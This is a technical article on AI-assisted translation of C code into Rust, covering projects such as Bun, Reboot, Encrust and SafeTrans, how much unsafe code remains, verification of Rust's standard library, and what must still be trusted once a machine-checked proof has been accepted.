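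The laboratory judges correctness with the test-based benchmark from the first section. Intel has the most detailed results from a translator built for the programme, and at best its translator completed 75 of 80 projects. Arvinte and Cornelius also kept prompts short as projects grew by giving the model the full code only of functions that the current one calls directly, and just the signatures (names and types) of the rest. Translation quality didn't suffer, which makes sense because a Rust signature contains everything the compiler needs to check that a call is memory-safe.

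Wallach asks whether the TRACTOR programme is still necessary now that language models are so good. It is, because TRACTOR has to persuade a team to abandon its old C, and evidence of equivalence is harder to produce than a translation. Bun's team wrote the tests, knew what they covered and could decide for itself that passing them was enough. Stenberg also has very good tests but remains unpersuaded, mostly for reasons that a proof of equivalence would not address.

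### What tests miss and live use finds

The checks in these projects differ mainly in where their inputs come from, and each source of inputs leaves different errors undetected.

| Project | Main check | What can get through |
|---|---|---|
| Bun | The project's own tests | Uses that no test covers, such as a project with 300,000 long file names |
| giflib | Differential fuzzing against the C | Sequences of calls that the fuzzer never makes |
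| Messages API | Verification in production | Requests that nobody has sent yet |
| curl rewrites | curl's own tests, by Stenberg's account | Behaviour that applications rely on but no test covers |
| Reboot | Tests supplied for each program | The errors behind the 8% to 38% of held-out tests that failed |
| TRACTOR | Expected results for each benchmark program | Differences on any other input |

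A proof of equivalence for any of these projects is still some way off. The longest C program whose translation Kim and colleagues proved equivalent was the 312-line QOI library, and Bun has more than 1,700 times as many lines. Bun's new version also intentionally behaves differently from the old one in at least 128 cases, so anyone attempting a proof would first have to list the allowed differences.

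Real use can reveal errors that depend on a user's setup, which test authors rarely think to reproduce. A large test suite missed three such errors in Bun 1.4.0, though the translation may or may not have caused them. On Macs, Bun failed to find some servers whose addresses came from a company's private network. It also failed to build an executable in a Windows folder opened from Linux, and its worker threads would not start if another library had replaced one of JavaScript's built-in objects.

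It can also expose faults that never change a program's output. One of the regressions in Bun 1.4.1 kept data in memory for as long as a timer was running, up to an hour in the published example, but every function still returned the right value. A comparison of outputs would miss this fault, which would show only as rising memory use on a busy server.

The more live requests shadowing compares, the lower the error rate it can rule out. If a share p of requests would get a wrong answer, the chance of seeing no differences in N requests is (1 − p)ᴺ, which falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N. A million matching requests therefore suggest that fewer than three in a million go wrong, but a service that handles a billion requests a month could still give 3,000 wrong answers in that time. The estimate also assumes that requests are independent and that next month's resemble this month's, so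 it does not apply to requests crafted by an attacker.

The faulty unsigned `sum` would pass such a comparison for as long as every request stayed below n = 65,537.

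## How much safer is the rewritten code?

The faulty Rust `sum` returns wrong totals, but it contains no unsafe code and accesses no memory it shouldn't. A translation can avoid unsafe code without behaving like its source, and vice versa. Among the six interpreters that Wang and colleagues translated, C2Rust's versions of awk, gnu-bc, wren and pocketpy pass every provided test, but each declares between 1,199 and 7,701 raw pointers, which are addresses that Rust doesn't check. Reboot's versions of all six have no raw pointers or unsafe blocks, but each fails some of its held-out tests.

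### What safe Rust prevents

Safe Rust means Rust without unsafe code. The table compares what happens to common mistakes in C and in safe Rust.

| Mistake | In C | In safe Rust |
|---|---|---|
| Using memory after freeing it | Undefined | Does not compile |
| Data race (threads use the same memory without coordination, and at least one changes it) | Undefined | Does not compile |
| Going past the end of an array | Undefined | Panics |
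| Following a null pointer | Undefined | References are never null, so the code must handle a missing value explicitly |
| Integer overflow | Undefined if signed, wraps if unsigned | Panics in debug builds, wraps in release builds by default |
| Recursion that exhausts the stack | Usually crashes | Crashes |
| Never freeing memory (a leak) | Possible | Possible, but less common |
| A wrong formula or a missing check | Wrong result | Wrong result |

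A panic is much better than letting an attacker overwrite memory, but it can still stop a service. Bun's Zig code had an array index that was off by one, and the agents copied it into the Rust. The undersized blocks for file names then made the error reachable, and Rust panicked where the Zig build for Linux and macOS would have written past the end of the array. Some of this protection was available without a rewrite. Sumner points out that Zig would also have panicked in its safety-checked build mode, which Bun used only on Windows.

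To test the security benefit, Wang and colleagues put 20 published vulnerabilities back into the C code of mujs, translated it with Reboot, and ran the original attack inputs on both versions. Thirteen of the 20 were direct memory errors, such as buffer overflows and uses after free, and none of these corrupted memory in the Rust version. Ten of the 13 were eliminated, but in the other three the attack input still crashed the program by exhausting the stack or the available memory. Two of the three vulnerabilities that involved endless recursion also remained, because Rust's stack is finite too.

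Both logic errors also disappeared, which safe Rust alone can't explain. Reboot's redesign may have removed them, or the model may have known the published fixes, a possibility Wang and colleagues raise for the whole experiment. This translation also failed 22% of the held-out tests, so some of its behaviour changed unintentionally.

The redesign also had drawbacks. The C version of mujs has its own garbage collector, which Reboot replaced with reference counting, which frees an object once nothing refers to it. This removed at least one vulnerability in the collector, but two objects that refer to each other now stay in memory indefinitely. In five of the six interpreters, the median test took 1.28 to 1.51 times as long as in C. Wang and colleagues compare this slowdown to the one caused by tools that add memory checks to C programs. Those tools and the no-crash proofs described earlier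 can both protect old C code without any risk of mistranslating it.

### Why a line-by-line translation stays unsafe

In Rust, every value has one owner, and Rust frees the value when its owner goes out of scope. Other code can borrow the value through a reference, but the reference can't outlive the value. While one reference is being used to change the value, no other reference to it may be in use.

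C pointers have no such rules. This function removes a node from a circular list in which every node stores the addresses of both its neighbours:

```c
struct node { int value; struct node *prev, *next; };

void remove_node(struct node *n) {
    n->prev->next = n->next;
    n->next->prev = n->prev;
}
```

Two neighbours point to each node, so neither can be its only owner, and code can change the node through either of them. A line-by-line translation has to keep the raw pointers:

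```rust
unsafe fn remove_node(n: *mut Node) {
    (*(*n).prev).next = (*n).next;
    (*(*n).next).prev = (*n).prev;
}
```

A safe version needs a different design. One option is to keep all the nodes in a single array and have each node store its neighbours' positions instead of their addresses:

```rust
struct Node { value: i32, prev: usize, next: usize }

fn remove_node(nodes: &mut [Node], n: usize) {
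    let (p, q) = (nodes[n].prev, nodes[n].next);
    nodes[p].next = q;
    nodes[q].prev = p;
}
```

Rust panics if a position is outside the array, so a bad position can no longer reach memory beyond it. But a position can go out of date just as a pointer can. If the program has reused a removed node's place for a new one, code that still holds the old position will change the wrong node. This is a logic error, whereas in C it would have been a use after free.

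The function also needs the whole array as an argument, so all its callers have to change, and often their callers too. This is awkward for systems that translate one function at a time. *ENCRUST* (Sim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) solves this with temporary wrappers. Each function gets a safe version and a wrapper with the old raw-pointer arguments, so existing callers keep working. Once the functions are translated, the system rewrites the calls and removes the wrappers where it can.

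Global variables cause similar trouble because any function can change them at any time. C2Rust translates them into a form that requires unsafe code for every access. An agent in Encrust examines every use of a variable and picks the simplest safe replacement, such as a constant or, for a counter, an atomic integer. It replaced 227 of 363 such variables.

### How much unsafe code is left

Sim and colleagues tested Encrust on seven Unix utilities and eight libraries, starting from C2Rust's output. Encrust removed 38% of the unsafe lines, compared with 23% for C2SaferRust using the same model, GPT-4o. It removed 65% of the places where the code follows a raw pointer, but only 15% of the unsafe calls, partly because calls to any remaining wrapper are unsafe. All 15 programs still passed their tests, but the tests run only 945 of the 2,366 functions.

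Reported shares of unsafe code are much lower for translators that have a model write the Rust directly. *Dependency-Guided Repository-Level C-to-Rust Translation with Reinforcement Alignment* (2026) reports that under 3% of lines are unsafe on two benchmarks, and 3.39% for one model on a harder benchmark. *AdaTrans* (2026) reports under 0.1% of lines. The paper attributes this to its method of looking up repair examples, but a model without that method produced unsafe code in 1.05% of programs, about the same as AdaTrans's 1.19%.

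*From C to Idiomatic Rust* (2026), which describes a 12,500-line C project that took 37 developer-hours to translate, deliberately leaves the number of unsafe blocks out of its main measures. C2Rust marks whole functions as unsafe, and a good rewrite replaces each mark with narrow blocks around the few calls that need them, so the count can rise as the code gets safer. Low counts can also be misleading. On the Unix utilities, another translator, EvoC2Rust, left fewer raw pointers than Encrust, but none of EvoC2Rust's translations compiled.

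| Translation | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AdaTrans | 97.94% of lines unsafe (C2Rust) | Under 0.1% of lines |
| C2SaferRust, as run by Sim and colleagues | 138,169 unsafe lines (C2Rust) | 106,159 unsafe lines |
| Encrust, same 15 programs | 138,169 unsafe lines (C2Rust) | 85,914 unsafe lines |
| *From C to Idiomatic Rust*, client code only | About 86 unsafe blocks | 40 unsafe blocks |
| Reboot, six interpreters | 25,473 raw pointer declarations (C2Rust) | None |
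| Bun | No figure, as Zig doesn't mark unsafe code | About 4% of lines unsafe |

In Bun, 78% of the unsafe blocks are a single line that uses a pointer from C++ or calls a C library. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which AI generated in May, counted 13,365 unsafe blocks. It estimated that about 9,300 could become safe code and about 4,000 would have to stay unsafe. Sumner's figure in July was still around 13,000. The rewrite also left in place Bun's C++ code, about a fifth of the total, and the C and C++ libraries it includes, such as the database SQLite.

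Errors at these boundaries can be serious even when the surrounding Rust looks harmless. In one case, Bun's new code passed the address of a record to libuv, a C library, to close a connection. libuv finishes closing the connection later, but Rust freed the record as soon as the current block of code ended. libuv would then have used freed memory, and the final step of closing would have freed the record a second time. The code compiled, but a second Claude, which saw only the changed lines, caught the error before the merge.

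The audit also lists *unsound* functions, which Rust treats as safe even though a caller can trigger undefined behaviour through them without writing unsafe code. A percentage of unsafe lines doesn't reveal these functions.

### What SafeTrans found in 2,653 programs

Farrukh, Coskun and colleagues (2026), in *SafeTrans*, used a much larger sample to study what happens to existing flaws. Six models each translated 2,653 C programs into Rust. The programs were all solutions to programming-contest problems from CodeNet. If the Rust didn't compile, the model had up to five attempts to fix it using the compiler's messages. For the eight most frequent errors, SafeTrans then added an explanation of the broken rule and an example of a fix. Once the Rust compiled, the model had up to five more attempts to make it pass the tests.

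Repair raised GPT-4o's share of successful translations from 54% to 80%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 49% to 79%. The weakest model, Llama 3, went from 10% to 22%. Making the code compile was easier than making it correct. Of the 558 programs that had failed to compile, GPT-4o got 522 to compile, but only 43% of those passed all their tests.

The researchers ran a bounded model checker on the C programs and found 10,375 potential vulnerabilities. About 60% were buffer overflows or out-of-bounds array accesses. Another 2,859 were arithmetic overflows, 753 were null pointer errors and 196 were divisions by zero. Three tools that look for memory errors and undefined behaviour in Rust reported nothing in the translations. The researchers then examined arithmetic overflows and null pointers by hand and found that both could persist in the translations.

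Arithmetic overflows often remained in the translated code because release builds don't check for them. Rust has functions such as `checked_add` that report an overflow, but only 0.15% of the correct translations used them. An overflow in safe Rust can't corrupt memory by itself, but the program continues with a wrong number.

The null pointer example comes from GPT-4o's translation of a B+ tree, a structure that databases use for sorted data. To insert an item, the C code counts down from the number of keys to the insertion point, moving each item up one place. The Rust version loops over this range:

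```rust
for i in (num_keys..insertion_point).rev()
```

A Rust range must run from low to high, even if the loop then reverses it. With one key and an insertion at position 0, the translated loop's range is `1..0`, which is empty, so nothing moves and one pointer stays null. A later search follows that pointer in unsafe code and crashes. By Farrukh and colleagues' own account, the mistranslated loop caused the crash, although they present it as a vulnerability carried over from C.

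The study doesn't report what share of the 10,375 flaws survived, so it doesn't measure how much safer the Rust was. Only 0.9% to 4.4% of translations, depending on the model, contained any unsafe code, so most of the out-of-bounds errors probably became panics or disappeared.

Rust also doesn't prevent input-validation flaws, where a program accepts data it should reject. *When Code Crosses Borders* (2025) reports that 81% of these flaws survived translation by language models. In its C-to-Rust case study, 16.7% of translations introduced new vulnerabilities.

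### Should a translation copy old bugs?

Bradley and Sastry, in *The Great Refactor*, propose a $100 million project to translate 100 million lines of open-source code into Rust before 2030. They want the Rust to be both free of bugs and functionally equivalent to the original library, which is impossible if the original has bugs.

For memory errors, this conflict mostly goes away, because refinement lets the Rust do something sensible where the C is undefined. But, as with giflib, comparing outputs can't confirm that it does. Sim and colleagues discarded every fuzzing input that crashed the C program, and those are among the inputs on which the translation ought to be safer. Testers can run them separately, as Wang and colleagues did with the attacks on mujs, and require only that the Rust handle them without crashing.

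Bugs with defined behaviour are harder. The unsigned C `sum` returns a wrong total from n = 92,683, and a translation that returned an error there would be safer, but an equivalence check would reject it. Someone has to tell the check which differences are intended. If D is the set of inputs on which the behaviour should change, the check has two parts:

- For every input in D, the target meets a new requirement.
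- For every other input, the target gives the same result as the source.

For `sum`, D would contain every n from 92,683 up, and the new requirement would be to return an error for those inputs. D has to be as small as possible, and the check has to enforce the new requirement. If a tester just skipped every n above 50,000, the check would accept the faulty translation, which first goes wrong at n = 65,537.

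It is sometimes unclear which version's behaviour is the bug. When Bun's Rust version panicked on a stray byte that the Zig version had ignored, the team restored the old behaviour. Someone who cared only about rejecting malformed text might have chosen an error instead.

Bun's team mostly avoided the problem by translating the code first and improving it later. The agents copied the Zig code as closely as possible, so that the team could check the result with the old tests. Sumner plans to remove unsafe code and make the Rust more idiomatic gradually after the first release, with the drawback that users run the unsafe code in the meantime.

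### The unsafe code in Rust's own library

Even a Rust program with no unsafe code of its own relies on unsafe code in the standard library, which provides basics such as strings and growable arrays. In *Verifying the Rust Standard Library*, Cook, Delmas and colleagues count about 7,500 unsafe functions in the library and 3,000 safe functions that contain unsafe code. Speed is one of the main reasons for using unsafe code there, according to *Lessons Learned So Far From Verifying the Rust Standard Library (work-in-progress)* (2025). A mistake in this code can break memory safety in a program whose author wrote only safe Rust. Developers have reported over 74 such bugs in the last three years.

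In November 2024, Amazon Web Services and the Rust Foundation launched a contest to prove Rust's standard library free of undefined behaviour, with cash rewards for completed challenges. Contributors spent 15 months writing 725 harnesses by hand for Kani, the model checker that VERT also uses. Each harness calls one function with unknown inputs. The Rust Foundation's *How the Rust Standard Library Verification Contest Scaled Past Manual Proof Engineering* reports that progress levelled off around October 2025. Amazon's team therefore built Autoharness, a tool that writes harnesses automatically.

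Autoharness produced harnesses for 16,748 of the library's 33,955 functions, and Kani verified 11,970 of them. The programme for RustConf (2026) advertised the result as over 11,000 functions proved free of key memory-safety violations. Most of them, however, contain no unsafe code themselves:

| Kind of function | In the library | Verified with Autoharness |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | About 7,500 | 806 |
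| Safe, with unsafe code inside | About 3,000 | 970 |
| Other safe functions | About 23,500 | 10,194 |

The proofs in the last row still have value, because Kani follows each function's calls into any unsafe code they reach. The hand-written harnesses add at most 675 unsafe functions to the first row. Of the 806 already there, 622 passed without stated conditions on how callers must use them. Either these functions are harmless on every input, or they are dangerous in a way Kani doesn't check, such as data races or violations of Rust's rules about which pointers may refer to the same memory.

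One of the contest's deeper proofs covers 19 functions of the library's `LinkedList`, which has pointers in both directions, like the C example above. The proof holds for lists of any length and for any caller that Rust's type checker accepts, though it too leaves out some of the pointer rules. The proof tool, VeriFast, needed small changes to the code, so another step checks that the original refines the changed version.

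None of this work has found a previously unknown memory-safety vulnerability in the library. Cook and colleagues take that as evidence that Rust's existing tests work well. That is plausible, but some of the hardest code is still unverified. Autoharness skipped 9,635 functions because they are generic (they work with many types of data). Nobody has completed either of the two challenges on code that threads share.

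## What must still be trusted once a proof has been accepted?

The case for letting language models write proofs is that nobody has to trust the model, because the proof checker rejects any invalid proof. Kleppmann adds that the checker is a small program that experts have verified, so an invalid proof has almost no chance of passing. Programmers could then stop reading AI-written code, just as they don't read a compiler's machine code.

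Proofs also take much less work to produce now, as Kleppmann predicted. By 2009, verifying seL4, an operating-system kernel of 8,700 lines of C, had taken 20 person-years. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, report that verifying the smaller xv6 kernel took 102 days with AI agents, including the time to build the framework. They didn't need to read the proof, but they had to design the framework and many of the specifications, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper.

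A proof checker establishes only that a theorem follows from its definitions and axioms. The *trusted base* is everything that must be right for an accepted proof to hold for the running program.

### What has to be right

The first thing to trust is the statement that the agents proved. The faulty unsigned `sum` gives correct results up to n = 65,536, because 65,536 × 65,535 still fits in 32 bits. If a user restricts n to that range, the function has a valid proof, but the translation becomes wrong once someone adds a caller that passes a larger number. Statements can also exclude behaviour on purpose. For example, if an xv6 user types `echo xx > /sh`, which overwrites the command shell, Kaashoek and Zeldovich's theorem allows any output from then on.

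The proof also relies on a formal model of the language or machine, which defines what each instruction does. Even an official model can be wrong. Kaashoek and Zeldovich found a bug in the model they used, which RISC-V International had adopted for its processor design, and another in the tool that converts the model to Lean. If an error makes correct code look wrong, the proof gets stuck, which tends to expose the error. An error that makes wrong code look right is more dangerous because the proof still succeeds.

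R2C2, the system by Kim and colleagues, has a known simplification that could let it accept an incorrect translation. Compiled code sometimes contains values that the compiler has left unspecified. R2C2's model can't represent them, so it treats them as zero or null in the Rust program and as a form of undefined behaviour in the C program. Both changes make a proof easier. This is harmless if the Rust is entirely safe, because safe Rust never reads memory before setting it, but a translation with unsafe code could read such a value, and R2C2 might then accept it wrongly. Kim and colleagues confirmed by hand that the simplification made no difference to their reported counterexamples.

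Descriptions of library functions can be wrong too. The faulty `sum` calls `wrapping_mul`, and a description that left out the wrapping would hide the bug. But the descriptions don't have to be exact. R2C2's version of a C function may leave out some things the real function can do, because the Rust then has fewer C behaviours it can match. Its version of a Rust function may include extra behaviours, because the proof then has to cover more. Adding behaviours to the C version, or leaving them out of the Rust version, could let a wrong translation through.

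The proof also relies on code that gives the source and target the same input, which in R2C2 is the drivers. If both drivers passed on only the lowest 16 bits of n, the faulty `sum` would be accepted, because 16 bits can't hold a number large enough to expose the bug. VERT's bounded check failed at this step because it gave the two programs different inputs and never compared the results.

In R2C2, an AI agent decides which C argument matches which Rust argument, but Kim and colleagues don't include this step in their list of trusted components. A bad match would usually make the theorem false, so no proof would succeed. But if the C function is `subtract(a, b)` and the Rust version takes `b` first, the agent could pair the arguments by name and prove the translation correct. A caller that kept the old order would then get a result with the wrong sign.

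The compiler must still be trusted. R2C2's theorem is about LLVM's intermediate language, so a compiler bug could still produce a faulty program. The compiler settings also matter. Kim and colleagues compile with light optimisation, which by default turns off Rust's overflow checks. If a C function and its Rust translation both return `n + 1` for an unsigned `n`, both wrap to 0 at the largest value under these settings and the proof succeeds, but a debug build of the same Rust panics there.

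Finally, one must trust the proof checker and the axioms it accepts. Lean's checker has a small core, the kernel, and a separate program called the elaborator, which converts what people write into the kernel's language. The Ethereum Foundation points out that a bug in the elaborator can't make a contradiction provable, but it might lead the kernel to accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

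People can also add axioms. Runtime Verification's *Verifying Linux's Rust Code* describes a proof about Binder, the Linux component that Android apps use to communicate. The proof shows that the code for unpacking Binder messages never panics and returns either a valid object or an error for every input from a user's program. The proof has no gaps, but it takes as an axiom one fact about `size_of`, the function that gives a type's size in bytes.

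### The two inventories

The table lists these parts for R2C2 and for the no-crash proofs by Anthropic and its partner Theorem.

| Part | R2C2 (LLVM's intermediate language) | Anthropic and Theorem (machine code) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | The Rust refines the C on the permitted inputs | The program exits normally on every input under 64 MB |
| Formal model | The intermediate language, its memory, and the parser that loads it into Rocq | RISC-V instructions, Linux's behaviour and a fixed memory budget |
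| Library descriptions | 25 C functions, 49 Rust functions and 29 operations built into LLVM | None for code inside the binary |
| Input connection | Two drivers and the matching of arguments | The fuzzing harness and its conversion into a specification |
| Compiler | Clang, the Rust compiler and LLVM | None |
| Proof checker | Rocq's kernel, plus eight axioms from existing libraries | Rocq's kernel |

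The second kind of proof requires trusting fewer parts, but that doesn't make it more informative, because a no-crash theorem can still allow wrong answers that R2C2's theorem rules out.

EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing its trusted components and the proofs for programs that needed no changes, and has invited others to check them.

### Moving the proof down to the binary

A proof about machine code doesn't depend on the compiler, the linker or a formal definition of C or Rust. For xv6, Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved their theorem about the exact files the build produces, so a bug in any build tool would have shown up as code that doesn't meet the specification. The same machine model works for code written in any language, including hand-written assembly.

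The proof needs a model of the processor and of how the operating system starts a program and handles its requests. Anthropic and Theorem linked their programs with musl, a compact C standard library. Most Linux servers and desktops use glibc, which does far more. Leip reports that a simple C program with glibc on x86 executes about ten times as many distinct instructions before reaching `main` as one with musl on RISC-V. The string comparison function in musl has 14 instructions, including four jumps. The version glibc used on Zellic's test machine has 316 instructions, including 45 jumps.

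glibc chooses this version according to the processor, so on a different one it may run code that the proof never covered. Zellic's theorem therefore assumes one specific processor. It also assumes that Linux never refuses a request for memory and that nothing outside the program interferes with it. It even allows the program to crash before reaching `main`.

Binary proofs seem best suited to software shipped as one fixed build for known hardware. For a library that thousands of people compile for themselves, a source-level or intermediate-level proof may cover more of what they run, but it requires trusting their compilers.

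### What the models leave out

Most of these models leave out running time. R2C2's traces record inputs and results, so a Rust version that took a thousand times as long as the C could still count as a correct translation. In cryptographic code, this omission can hide a security flaw. If a function takes longer when a bit of the key is 1, an attacker can learn the key by timing it, even though every result is right.

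R2C2 and the no-crash proofs also leave out threads. The xv6 proof covers eight processor cores running at once, but it assumes that other cores see one core's writes in the order it made them. The RISC-V standard allows chips to reorder those writes, and the theorem doesn't apply to chips that do.

Floating-point results can depend on compiler settings. Some processors can multiply and add in a single operation that rounds once instead of twice. If a = 1 + 2⁻³⁰ and b = 1 + 2⁻²⁹, computing a² − b in ordinary double precision gives 0, because a² rounds to b. The combined operation gives 2⁻⁶⁰, so a test for zero would have the opposite result. Kim and colleagues tell Clang not to combine the two steps in C code, and their proofs don't cover builds that combine them.

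The projects treat running out of memory in three different ways. R2C2 allows memory requests to fail, which is why it rejected two of the translations. The no-crash proofs give each program a fixed memory budget, and Zellic assumes that requests always succeed. Kim and colleagues note that they could make the same assumption as Zellic, which would remove the reason for rejecting those two translations.

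The same source code can produce a different program on a different processor or operating system. C's `long` type has 64 bits on 64-bit Linux but 32 on Windows, so R2C2's proofs, which are about Linux code, don't apply to a Windows build of the same source.

### A buffer overflow beneath a verified library

Fuzzing exposed a failure in the trusted base of lean-zip, the Lean version of zlib with the round-trip theorem. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an experiment in which Claude fuzzed the library without knowing that it was verified. In about 19 hours, 16 fuzzers ran it 105 million times and found a buffer overflow outside lean-zip's own code.

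A ZIP archive records the compressed size of each file inside it. In one 156-byte test archive, the recorded size is 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, the largest 64-bit number. lean-zip's archive reader doesn't compare this number with the archive's real size. It calls Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every compiled Lean program relies on, to read that many bytes.

The runtime adds a 24-byte header to the size of the data to calculate how much memory to reserve. The total, 2⁶⁴ + 23, doesn't fit in 64 bits and wraps around to 23, much as the product in the faulty `sum` does. The runtime therefore reserves about 23 bytes, then allows the read to write up to 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes there.

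The round-trip theorem is still true. In Lean's logic, an array of bytes has no address and can't overflow, and anyone who applies the theorem to the compiled program assumes that the runtime handles arrays just as safely. That assumption was false for every version of Lean up to April 2026, so the bug affects other Lean programs too. The experiment also showed that a somewhat less extreme false size crashes the program by using up its memory. That crash is caused by the missing check in the unverified archive reader.

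The fuzzers found no memory errors in the verified code. This is weaker evidence for the proofs than it looks, because Lean, like safe Rust, prevents most memory errors even in unverified code. The experiment also looked for crashes and memory errors rather than wrong output. Better evidence comes from Csmith, which tests C compilers by comparing the results of the programs they compile. In 2011 it found bugs in the unverified front end of the compiler CompCert but none in the verified optimisation passes.

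### Why definitions are harder to check than proofs

Keles (2026) argues in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that a verification claim is harder to check than a bug report. A bug report comes with an input that anyone can run, but a proof covers all inputs, so it can be undone by a mistake in the definitions, the model or the prover, which no checker reviews. Other researchers spent years examining and building on seL4 and CompCert, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has multiplied the amount of software by ten and the amount of "formally verified" software by a thousand, which is far too much for that kind of review. He therefore wants people to stop saying "formally verified" and state which properties they proved and what they trusted.

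Tolmach and Klaus (2026), of the company Runtime Verification, similarly argue from practice in *The proof is in the spec* that the hard part is now choosing the specification, the model and the assumptions. In one of their examples, a language model had to formalise a deliberately wrong step: if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The language model declared x to be a whole number. No whole power of 3 equals 5, so the condition is impossible and the false claim becomes provable.

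In one benchmark, Claude had to model the code of etcd, a database that keeps copies on several machines in agreement. Claude mostly reproduced the specification from the appendix of a well-known paper on the method etcd uses. That specification passed every check but had little to do with etcd's code. Across leading models, the specifications scored nearly 100% on syntax and about 46% on matching the real program. Better models will probably raise the second figure, but a proof checker still won't detect the mismatches that remain.

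These arguments apply less strongly to translation than to software in general. R2C2 takes its specification from the old program and its model of the code from the compiler, the kind of mechanical method that Tolmach and Klaus recommend. Experts can review R2C2's definition of a correct translation once, and it can then be used for every program. But the set of library descriptions grows as programs call more functions. Kim and colleagues needed 103 descriptions for programs averaging 13 lines, and a real project would call many more functions.

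Code can be proved to meet a specification that doesn't suit its purpose. Fedorin (2026) argues in *So You Want to Build a Mainstream Formally Verifiable Language* that whether a specification is suitable usually depends on the world outside the program, so a better language or prover can't settle it. Translation avoids much of this problem when users are already happy with what the old program does.

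### How far the replies go

One reply to Keles is to shrink the trusted base, as binary proofs do. Keles welcomes this but thinks it solves only a small part of the problem, because the models of the processor and of Linux are still large. Leip answers that the work on such models only has to be done once. The same RISC-V and Linux models support the proofs for all 123 of Anthropic and Theorem's libraries, so a careful review of the models benefits every library, though an error in them could also affect every library.

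Independent checkers reduce the need to trust any single proof checker. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, in 13 million lines of Lean. A tool called comparator confirmed that the proof established the intended statement and used only Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written kernel also accepted it. These checks make an undetected error in the proof very unlikely. But Fermat's theorem fits on one line and mathematicians agree on what it means, whereas a theorem about software depends on thousands of lines of definitions, and both kernels would accept a wrong definition.

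Definitions therefore need their own tests. If a formal model can run, testers can give it and the real system the same inputs and compare the results, as Dasu and colleagues did with Heimdall's model and the Linux kernel. Tolmach and Klaus suggest doing this for any such model. These tests can miss errors, but many proofs can share one well-tested model.

Simple tests can also show whether a theorem has any content. The theorem about xv6 doesn't require any output, but Kaashoek and Zeldovich point out that anyone can run xv6 in an emulator, type `echo hello world` and see the reply.

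Planting bugs tests the whole trusted base at once. Testers could change a proved translation so that its answer differs from the C program's on some permitted input where the C behavior is defined, then ask the agents to prove it again. If the agents succeeded, at least one trusted part would be wrong. Their failure would be weaker evidence that the base is sound, because agents also fail to prove true statements.
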